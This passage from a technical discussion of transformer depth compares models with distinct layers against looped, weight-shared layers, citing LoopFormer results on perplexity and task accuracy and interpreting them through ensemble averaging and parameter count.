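Looping also gives a rough measure of how much deeper models gain from having different weights in each layer. In *LoopFormer*, Ciccone, Taati and Jeddi (2026) compared a 24-layer model of about a billion parameters with one that loops three layers eight times, which needs the same amount of computation. They trained all the models on 25 billion tokens.

| Model | Distinct layers | Layers run | Perplexity | Average accuracy on language tasks |
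|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, deep | 24 | 24 | 9.49 | 45.3% |
| Standard, shallow | 12 | 12 | 9.98 | 44.9% |
| Simple loop | 3 | 24 | 10.91 | 42.9% |
| LoopFormer | 3 | 24 | 10.28 | 44.8% |

The simple loop did clearly worse than the 24-layer model, and even than the 12-layer model, which used half the computation. LoopFormer gives the shared layers two inputs, how far processing has progressed and how large a step to take, much as procedural assembly would suggest. This closed more than 40% of the perplexity gap. In a version of the simple loop that could stop early, running eight loops instead of four lowered perplexity only from 11.66 to 11.60, because later passes changed the state very little.

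These results are hard to explain if extra layers merely repeat one operation. Ensemble averaging explains them better, since layers with the same weights tend to make the same errors, which averaging can't cancel. But the looped models also have far fewer parameters, so they can store less. A fairer comparison would widen the three shared layers to match the 24-layer model's parameter count, although each pass would then take more computation.
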